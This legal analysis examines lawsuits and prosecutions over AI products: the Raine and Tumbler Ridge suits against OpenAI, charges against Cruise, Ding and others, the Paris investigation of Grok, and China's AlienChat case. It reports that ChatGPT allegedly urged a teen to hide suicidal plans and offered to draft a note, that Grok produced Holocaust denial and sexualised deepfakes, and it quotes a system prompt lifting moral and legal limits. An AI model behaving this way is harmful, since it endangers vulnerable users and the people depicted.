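The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. By their account, it gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note.

The Raines also connect Adam's death to particular decisions at OpenAI. In May 2024, five days before launching its GPT-4o model, the company allegedly replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss suicide with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The Raines say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nothing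 ended the conversations or alerted his parents. They point out that the company did automatically block requests for copyrighted text.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the full chat history showed Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Insurance Journal, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had told it people ignored his cries for help. The company also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, saying its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. Edelson replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

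The hundred referrals could help either side, because they suggest that the safeguards often worked but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. A jury could find OpenAI negligent on that evidence without deciding what any manager knew. A prosecutor would probably need proof that managers understood how dangerous the new instruction was for suicidal users. The Raines allege that Altman overruled safety staff to launch GPT-4o sooner, but their case has not yet gone to trial.

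### The families of shooting victims

The people killed in a shooting may never have used the chatbot, so their families must explain why its developer owed them any duty. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In August 2026 a survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). The Florida attorney general's criminal investigation also concerns the shooting. In the civil litigation, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

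On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local secondary school, and finally herself. According to one of the complaints against OpenAI, the company's automated system had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". The families allege that a safety team read the conversations and urged managers to tell the police, but that the managers only closed the account. She then opened another. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The plaintiffs call the failure to do so a "conscious decision", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

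American law generally does not require anyone to report another person's violent plans. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. The families can argue that OpenAI's safety staff were in a similar position once they had read the conversations. OpenAI can reply that it has more than a billion users and is not their therapist, and that the patient in *Tarasoff* had threatened an identifiable woman. A broad duty to report would also expose many harmless people to police attention. OpenAI says it notifies the police when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

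Even if OpenAI had a duty to report her, the families must show that a call to the police in June would probably have prevented an attack the following February. They also argue, without relying on such a call, that GPT-4o was a defective product because its design led it to reinforce violent thoughts.

A prosecutor would face the opposite problem from the one in *Raine*. If the families are right, people at OpenAI knew about the danger, and the company's records probably show who they were. But staying silent is a crime only if the law already imposes a duty to act, and OpenAI probably had no such duty.

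OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge cases moved to Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company filed dozens of motions in September 2026, arguing that the cases involve British Columbia's police, mental-health care, gun laws and schools. Most of the witnesses and records are also in British Columbia. The move could also save OpenAI a lot of money. British Columbia compensates bereaved relatives mainly for lost income and services, which may be very little when a child dies, while California also compensates them for lost love and companionship. Canadian courts also cap damages for pain and suffering.

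### How many suits are pending

At least 57 known suits accuse OpenAI of contributing to deaths or injuries:

- Twelve are in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which includes *Raine*. The court ordered the coordination in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).
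- Four more began in San Francisco on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix report that the advocacy group behind them, Tech Justice Law, expects them to join the coordinated proceeding.
- Thirty-seven concern Tumbler Ridge, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.
- At least two concern Florida State University.
- One in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge let it proceed alongside a related state case.
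- One concerns a woman with epilepsy whose parents say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The true number is probably higher, because some of the twelve plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they would file more. One judge handles the preparation of all the coordinated cases, but unlike in the *Bartz* class action, each family keeps its own claim because each death has a different history.

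No suit of this kind is known to have reached a verdict. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that the San Francisco families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. One is the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, so the question of when foreign families can sue in California may come up there too.

### Whether chatbot output is protected speech

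The First Amendment protects most speech from civil damages as well as criminal punishment. Character Technologies argued that courts had "consistently" dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, even when the speech had allegedly led a minor to suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes extensive precedent for this argument, and *McCollum* is a good example. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output.

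Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", though she let them invoke their users' right to receive speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, considers her analysis cursory. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds it odd that the company could rely on listeners' rights when it was not a listener and might not be claiming to be the publisher either.

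The families' best reply is that they are suing over a product's design. The Florida State widow has also told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. But a chatbot's design is hard to separate from its expression. A missing age check is clearly design, while a message that praises suicide looks much more like expression, even if the company's training choices made such messages likely. If courts protected the messages, families could still sue over the missing age check, but they would struggle to prove that it caused a death without relying on what the chatbot wrote.

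Speech loses much of its protection when the speaker means to help with a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals. Free speech would therefore be a much weaker defence for a developer whose staff wanted users to commit crimes than for one that was merely careless.

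### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot

OpenAI has invoked Section 230 against the Raines, according to an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so Conway's ruling does not help settle whether it applies.

OpenAI would have difficulty relying on Section 230, because it covers only information from somebody else, and ChatGPT generates its own sentences. The statute treats anyone who helps to create content as a provider of that content. At a 2023 hearing in a case against Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text generated by AI would not be protected. A developer can answer that its model only responds to what the user typed by recombining what other people wrote. That argument is plausible when a chatbot repeats a web page nearly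 word for word, but weak when it composes a personal message to a suicidal teenager.

Families can also avoid the question by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of teenagers killed in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the parents blamed Snap's own feature rather than anything a user had posted. Section 230 does not block federal prosecutions, though it can limit state ones.

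### Whether the user's own act breaks the chain of causation

Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which ended the responsibility of anyone who had been careless earlier. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that this defence defeats a negligence claim if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, but not if the defendant's negligence had left the person unable to control it. OpenAI can use this rule and also argue that Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts were a cause unrelated to ChatGPT.

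The Raines answer that ChatGPT only needs to have been a "substantial factor" in the death, even if there were others. Their product claims also treat a suicidal teenager's use of the chatbot as foreseeable. If OpenAI expected such conversations and wrote instructions for them, the company will find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The family still has to show that a different design would probably have changed the outcome, and the evidence on that will differ from death to death.

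A civil jury can also divide the blame. If it values a family's losses at $10 million and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the user and 40% to the company, the family would receive $4 million. A criminal jury must either convict or acquit. Evidence of the user's troubled history that reduces a civil award could leave a criminal jury with a reasonable doubt about causation.

In the shooting cases, someone else's deliberate crime comes between the chatbot and the death. Such a crime normally breaks the chain of causation unless the defendant could have foreseen it. The flag on Van Rootselaar's account therefore helps the families argue both causation and the duty to warn.

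### What civil discovery could give a prosecutor

Families can sometimes recover the conversations from the dead person's phone or account, but only the company has the records of who saw the warnings, what the safety testers reported and why a rule changed. The Raines have sued ten unnamed employees as "John Does" and intend to name them once they learn who made the decisions, which a prosecutor would also need to know.

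Some of this evidence becomes public when a party files it in court. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) explains that the company submitted Adam's chat transcripts under seal, and that his family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Companies usually ask for a protective order to limit who can see material that the parties exchange outside the public file. Prosecutors may still be able to get it, because in 1995 the federal appeals court that covers California held that a grand jury subpoena overrides a civil protective order. A confidential settlement cannot block such a subpoena either.

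Plaintiffs can also question managers under oath before trial. Prosecutors can later use the managers' answers against them, and a deliberate lie about something important is perjury. Refusing to answer can count against a manager in the civil case, so defendants who face both civil and criminal cases often ask the judge to pause the civil one.

Having the documents does not guarantee a conviction. Civil suits against Ford had uncovered some of the internal papers that Cosentino wanted to show the Pinto jury, but the judge excluded most of his documents. The 377 flags on Adam's messages would show only that OpenAI's software had detected a danger, and a prosecutor would still have to find an employee who knew about it. For Tumbler Ridge, the most useful evidence would be any messages in which the safety team recommended calling the police, and the managers' replies.

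## What US prosecutors have charged in the AI industry, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, federal prosecutors in AI industry cases have accused people of lying to a regulator or to investors, stealing secrets, evading export rules and hiding a recording device. None of these cases has required anyone to explain to a jury why a model behaved as it did. Prosecutors could look for intent in the same places as in any fraud or theft case, such as shipping papers, camera footage and what the accused told other people.

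| Accused | Crime charged | State of mind required | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, a robotaxi company | Falsifying a record (18 U.S.C. § 1519) | Intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation | Deferred prosecution agreement |
| Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate | Securities fraud and wire fraud | Intent to deceive | Charged in April 2025 |
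| Linwei Ding, formerly of Google | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, knowing that this would harm the owner | Convicted, appealing |
| The same | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | Intent to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft would | Convicted by the jury, then acquitted by the judge |
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Smuggling and unlawful export of AI chips | Knowledge that the export was illegal | Guilty pleas |
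| Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI | Intercepting oral communications (18 U.S.C. § 2511) | Intent to record | Pleaded not guilty |

### Cruise's report of a crash

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street against a red light, according to Local News Matters (2024). The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with critical injuries.

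Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees summarised the crash on a video call the morning after it happened, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the report had to include "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a second report ten days after the crash.

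The Justice Department's investigation of Cruise became public in January 2024 (Liedtke, 2024). In November federal prosecutors charged the company with giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. They filed the charge as a criminal information, which doesn't go through a grand jury and, in a serious federal case, requires the defendant's consent. Cruise admitted the offence and signed a deferred prosecution agreement that required it to pay a $500,000 fine, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year for three years.

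The evidence of intent was mixed. Cruise sent the regulator a video of the dragging, which suggests it was not determined to hide it. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not show that employees had meant to mislead regulators. The firm mainly blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to officials. But it also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the morning's calls with officials. Cruise's written report to the regulator is harder to excuse, because the regulator had asked specifically what happened after the impact and Cruise had ten days to correct its answer. Cruise accepted responsibility, so no jury weighed this evidence.

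A charge over the driving would have been much harder to prove. E&E News' *Cruise pays fine, avoids criminal case for automated vehicle accident* notes that Cruise's car did not cause the original accident. To convict anyone for the dragging, prosecutors would have had to explain why the software missed a person under the car and show that somebody at Cruise had known of the danger and disregarded it. Injuring someone through bad driving is also usually a matter for state law, so federal prosecutors had no obvious charge to bring over the driving. Arizona prosecutors could charge the backup driver after Uber's fatal crash in 2018, but Cruise's car had nobody in the driving seat. To prove the charge they did bring, federal prosecutors needed only to compare what Cruise's employees knew with what the company wrote.

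The criminal fine was smaller than the civil penalty, although $500,000 is the usual maximum criminal fine for a company. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported that Cruise had agreed in September 2024 to pay the regulator $1.5 million for the same failure to report the crash fully. California had already revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise had recalled all 950 of its cars.

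Prosecutors said they agreed to the deal partly because Cruise had cooperated. Once it learned of their investigation, Cruise had told them about its internal one and offered to help. It had also published its findings, shared some confidential legal documents, made witnesses available, and made sure that the employees it held responsible no longer worked there. The Justice Department announced no charges against those employees. General Motors' agreement over its ignition switches had likewise led to no charges against executives.

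### Lying to investors about what an AI product does

Saniger allegedly misled investors about whether his startup Nate used AI to do its product's main job. The product was an app that promised to buy things from any online shop with a single tap. Saniger told investors that AI completed the purchases without human involvement, according to the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*. He raised more than $40 million from venture capital investors between 2019 and 2022, according to Investment Executive's *Startup CEO charged in AI washing case*. ("AI washing" means exaggerating how much a product uses AI.)

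Federal prosecutors in New York allege that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. They say hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. They cite Saniger's efforts to hide this as evidence that he knew. They accuse him, in the indictment quoted by GMA Network, of giving false reasons for keeping the automation figures secret, such as that the data was a "trade secret".

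Prosecutors and the SEC both filed their cases on 9 April 2025 (Leiva, 2025). The two cases concern the same statements, but prosecutors must show that Saniger meant to deceive investors. The SEC invokes Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, and under parts of that section it needs to show only that he was careless about the truth, so he could lose the civil case even if he had honestly misunderstood how his app worked.

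A jury can decide who processed the orders without knowing anything about machine learning, because the contractors can testify and the company's payments to them are on record. It would be much harder to prosecute a developer for exaggerating the safety of a model that really exists. "Safe" is vaguer than "automated", and the developer could say that it honestly relied on its own tests. Prosecutors would have a good case if the model had plainly failed those tests and an executive had told investors that it passed.

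### Stealing Google's AI secrets

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* puts the total at more than 1,000 files, of which 105 documents formed the core of the case. According to the original indictment, Ding disguised the copying by pasting material into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those.

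While working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyers said he had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. "The government is asking you to speculate," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage.

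Both sets of charges concerned the same files, but to prove espionage, prosecutors also had to show that Ding intended to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. They relied partly on his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he wanted to help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria, who had also decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, ruled that the evidence of this intent was insufficient. He let the theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

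Prosecutors can appeal this kind of acquittal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Unlike a jury's acquittal, it leaves a guilty verdict that an appeals court could restore without a second trial.

Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

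The prosecutors had Ding's files, his pitches to investors and an application in his own words, but failed to prove what he intended for the Chinese government. In a case about a chatbot's answers, prosecutors would probably have much less evidence of what any one person at the developer intended.

### Smuggling AI chips

Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to some countries, including China, so the government does not have to show that a shipment harmed anyone. The best evidence of willfulness is often the effort made to disguise the shipment.

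Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawfully exporting Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. Arnold & Porter (2025) put the chips' value at $160 million or more. Hsu and the company had received more than $50 million in transfers from China, according to The Dallas Express. Local television reports described Hao Global as a shell company and mentioned falsified shipping documents (Click2Houston, 2025, on the prosecutors' press conference). TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* adds that members of the wider network relabelled chips "SANDKYAN".

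The Justice Department announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, along with charges against two other businessmen. The same day, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China (The Wire China, 2026). This did not help Hsu, because he had exported the chips without the licences the law required at the time. The change could still make it harder to persuade a jury or a sentencing judge that such exports are a grave threat to national security.

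Prosecutors have brought several similar cases. In November 2025, they charged four people accused of sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to CyberScoop. The Next Web reports that prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers for AI, over exports to China. In Hsu's case, prosecutors did not charge Nvidia, which made the chips, because the charges concerned what Hsu and his company did with them.

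### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, about six times in September near the room, which he had no permission to use. OpenAI then put a camera inside the room, which filmed him checking behind the television. He had also left a bag containing his wallet, identification and a second recording device in another room.

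The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. According to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), prosecutors allege that he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself and his family for 12 October. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the only charge, which carries up to five years in prison.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or spying. His lawyer wrote in a motion for his release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of either, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished, but on 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. To convict him of the existing charge, they need to prove that he planted the device to record conversations. They don't need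 to prove whom he meant to give the recordings to, which is a considerable advantage after the ruling on Ding's espionage counts.

OpenAI is the victim in this case, as Google was in Ding's, so both companies had good reason to help prosecutors. OpenAI used its own models to work out where the device had come from, then reported Alfozan to the FBI. Google said it had cooperated in Ding's case. A developer under investigation for its model's behaviour would have the same kinds of logs and witnesses, but its lawyers would probably contest many requests for them.

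### No known charges over what a model said or did

As far as is publicly known, no US prosecutor has charged an AI developer over what its model said or did. The Cruise case comes closest, because the investigation began with a mistake by an automated system, but prosecutors charged the company over its report of the incident. When people use models to commit crimes, prosecutors have charged the users. In 2024, for example, they accused a Wisconsin man of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children, but did not charge the software's developer.

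This is partly because American criminal law is divided between the states and the federal government. Homicide and assault are mostly state crimes, and outside fields such as food and medicines, there is no general federal crime of selling a dangerous product. Federal prosecutors who want to punish a company for a dangerous product therefore often charge it with lying about the danger, as they did with General Motors. A state or county prosecutor could charge a developer with manslaughter, but might have to do so on a budget as small as Cosentino's in the Pinto case.

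The lack of charges may also be because most of the incidents are recent. Prosecutors took 13 months to charge Cruise over a short report with an obvious omission, and an investigation into what a developer's managers knew about a chatbot's dangers could easily take several years.

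## Prosecutors in France and China go after chatbot makers, 2025 to 2026

Prosecutors in France and China have tried to hold people criminally responsible for what a chatbot produced, which no US prosecutor is known to have done. In Paris, they have asked judges to bring formal charges against Elon Musk and two companies he controls: xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and the social network X, where Grok replies to users' posts. In Shanghai, two people have received prison sentences for sexual conversations between their AI companion app and its users.

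### How the Paris investigation reached Grok

The French investigation was originally about X's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the posts each user sees. The Paris prosecutor's office said its cybercrime section received two reports on 12 January 2025 that the algorithm was aiding foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, and the other from a senior cybersecurity official. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Bothorel's complaints, which included Musk's "personal interventions" in running the platform. In July 2025 the prosecutors asked the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces, to investigate the company and individuals.

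X refused to hand over what the investigators wanted, which it said included the algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. It denied the allegations and accused the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech.

In November 2025 the prosecutors added Grok to the investigation after it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Newsday reports that Grok later posted that this was wrong. Around the new year, X users got Grok to generate large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. After French lawmakers complained, the prosecutors confirmed on 2 January 2026 that they would investigate those images too. Twelve days later X said that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in bikinis or similar clothing, but Hendrix notes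 that the restrictions did not fully work.

On 3 February, gendarmes searched X's Paris offices. The Parquet de Paris (2026) announced the same day that it had summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to interviews on 20 April, as the people who had run X in fact and in law. It had also summoned X employees as witnesses. The prosecutors described their approach as "constructive" and said they wanted X to comply with French law. X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and Musk called it a "political attack".

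In March the prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the SEC that someone might have deliberately stirred up the controversy over Grok's deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) to raise the value of X and xAI. American prosecutors are familiar with cases about misleading investors, but no US case based on this theory is publicly known.

The Justice Department refused to assist the French investigation. Countries usually obtain evidence from each other through mutual legal assistance treaties, and the treaty between France and the United States lets either country reject a request that would harm its essential interests. The refusal could matter a great deal because most records of how xAI set Grok's limits are probably in the United States.

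Musk did not appear on 20 April, as Turki (2026), in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*, reported, and neither did Yaccarino. On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Hendrix gives a translation of the nine alleged offences:

- Complicity in possessing sexual images of minors, and in distributing or offering them as an organised group
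- Collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means
- Processing personal data without proper security
- Fraudulently extracting data from a computer system, as an organised group
- Violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence
- Falsifying the operation of a computer system, as an organised group
- Publishing sexual montages or AI-generated sexual content showing people who had not consented
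- Running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, as an organised group
- Denying crimes against humanity, with the help of Grok

"Organised group" is an aggravating factor in French law that allows longer sentences.

Some of these accusations look stronger than others. French law has banned falsifying computer systems since 1988, mainly to stop outside hackers, and it is much less clear that a company can commit this crime by changing its own algorithm. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, months before Grok produced the Auschwitz post or the flood of deepfakes, so it is hard to see how she could be guilty over either. Hendrix argues that X will struggle to call the allegations baseless when so much of the evidence is public. The public evidence does show what Grok produced, but the images do not show what Musk or anyone else at the companies knew or intended.

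### What each step in the French case means

Some news reports made the May announcement sound more final than it was. The Washington Examiner's *French authorities elevate Musk and X investigation to criminal inquiry* (2026) said the prosecutors had announced "a slew of criminal charges" and filed an "introductory indictment". Davies, in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, described the investigation as becoming criminal, though it had been criminal from the start. The prosecutors had filed a *réquisitoire introductif*, which asks judges to investigate, and no judge had yet agreed there was enough evidence against anyone.

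| Step | What it means | In the Paris case |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Prosecutors direct the police and have charged nobody | Began in January 2025 |
| Voluntary interview (*audition libre*) | A suspect may answer questions, stay silent or leave | Musk and Yaccarino did not attend |
| Judicial investigation (*information judiciaire*) | An investigating judge takes over the search for evidence | Opened on 6 May 2026 |
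| Formal investigation (*mise en examen*) | A judge finds serious or consistent evidence that a named suspect probably took part | Requested; not known to have happened |
| Order for trial | The judge decides there is enough evidence to try the suspect | Not reached |
| Verdict | A court decides whether the defendant is guilty | Not reached |

*Mise en examen* is the nearest French equivalent of a charge, and journalists often translate it that way. But it comes while the judge is still gathering evidence, and the judge can later drop the case without a trial. The Parquet de Paris (2026) asked for this step against Musk, Yaccarino and the companies X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and X AI. It wants the judges to summon them and hear their side first. Reuters reports in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) that if they stay away, the judges can issue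 a warrant that has the same effect as a *mise en examen*. Missing the April interviews had no such consequence because attendance was optional, according to Bernama's *FRANCE OPENS JUDICIAL PROBE INTO MUSK AND X AFTER INTERVIEW NO-SHOW* (2026).

As far as is publicly known, the judges had not placed any of the five under formal investigation by early December 2026. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reports that in a book published in September, Johanna Brousse, the head of the cybercrime section, was still calling for the judges to take this step against Musk. Brousse had also led the investigation of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram. That case moved faster because the police arrested Durov when he landed near Paris in August 2024, and judges placed him under formal investigation within days.

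Musk can avoid that by staying out of France. The United States normally extradites people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, which rules out extradition for Holocaust denial. Extradition for the other alleged offenses is unlikely because the Justice Department has refused to help. A French court can try an absent defendant, but anyone convicted that way can usually get a new trial by challenging the judgment.

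### Why it is easier to start a criminal case in France

An American family that blames a chatbot for a death can sue but cannot make a prosecutor act, whereas a French victim can sometimes start a criminal case. For most offences, the victim must first report the crime to the police or a prosecutor. If the prosecutor declines the case or does nothing for three months, the victim can file a complaint with an investigating judge and become a *partie civile*, or civil party. The judge must then normally investigate, though the victim usually has to pay a deposit and risks a fine if the complaint is abusive.

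Victims can also join a case that prosecutors have started. As civil parties, they can see the file through their lawyers, ask the judge to question a witness or appoint an expert, and claim damages at the criminal trial. Associations have similar rights for some crimes. For example, a group that defends the memory of people deported by the Nazis can join a case over Holocaust denial if it has existed for at least five years.

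These rights partly explain why a dispute that would be a civil suit in California can become a criminal case in Paris. American plaintiffs sue largely to obtain a company's documents through discovery. French civil procedure has nothing as powerful, so a victim without inside evidence has good reason to prefer an investigating judge, who can order searches and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. In the X case, however, prosecutors chose to act on reports from politicians and an official, without anyone having to compel them.

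France also punishes some speech that the First Amendment protects. Denying the Holocaust in public has been a crime there since 1990, punishable by up to one year in prison and a €45,000 fine. An American prosecutor could not charge anyone for the Auschwitz post, whoever had written it. France's law on sexual deepfakes is also broader than the American one. Since 2024 France has banned publishing AI-generated sexual content that shows a person without their consent. When the person shown is an adult, the American TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires proof that the publication caused harm or was intended to.

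Companies are harder to convict under French law than under American law. A French company can be guilty of almost any crime, but only if one of its governing bodies or representatives committed it on the company's behalf. An ordinary employee's crime, which can be enough to convict an American company, is generally not enough. That may be why the prosecutors concentrated on the two people who ran X. Prosecutors must also prove intent for most serious offences, and complicity requires knowingly helping with the crime. Probably no manager read Grok's post about Auschwitz before it appeared, so the prosecutors may have to argue that managers knew what Grok tended to produce and kept it running.

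The investigation's main threat may be to the people who run the companies, because the fines are modest. An individual who runs a platform for illegal transactions as part of an organised group faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to €500,000. A company faces a fine of up to €2.5 million, five times the maximum for an individual, and a court can also ban it from certain activities. By comparison, the European Union had already fined X the equivalent of about $140 million, without a criminal trial, for breaking its rules on online platforms.

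### The Shanghai companion app

AlienChat was a Chinese app for talking to invented characters, advertised as offering companionship and emotional support. Two people created it in May 2023 using a language model from abroad, without the security assessment and registration that Chinese rules required. The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) uses the pseudonyms Wang and Li for them. Police detained them in April 2024 after a user complained. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had taken more than 3.6 million yuan (about $500,000) in membership fees, according to 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

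The most important evidence was the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types a message. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Wang and Li's prompt included the phrases "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court treated this wording as proof of intent. It also pointed to the app's popularity rankings and its rewards for people who created popular characters. The developers' review system checked the characters' backgrounds but did not really check the conversations.

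The users had produced more than four million chats, too many to read, so investigators took 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene, and these came from 141 of the 150 users. The sample excluded people who used the app for free. Paying users may have been more interested in sexual conversations, so 29% probably overstates the share across the whole app. But the court did not need an accurate overall share, because it found that the amount of obscene material, the number of members and the income were all far above the thresholds for a crime.

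In September 2025 the district court convicted both of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Both appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the first appeal hearing in January 2026 to get expert advice on the technology, and in May it heard an expert it had chosen. On 3 December 2026 the court changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material for profit but left the sentences unchanged, according to *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). Chinese criminal cases normally end after one appeal, so the judgment is final.

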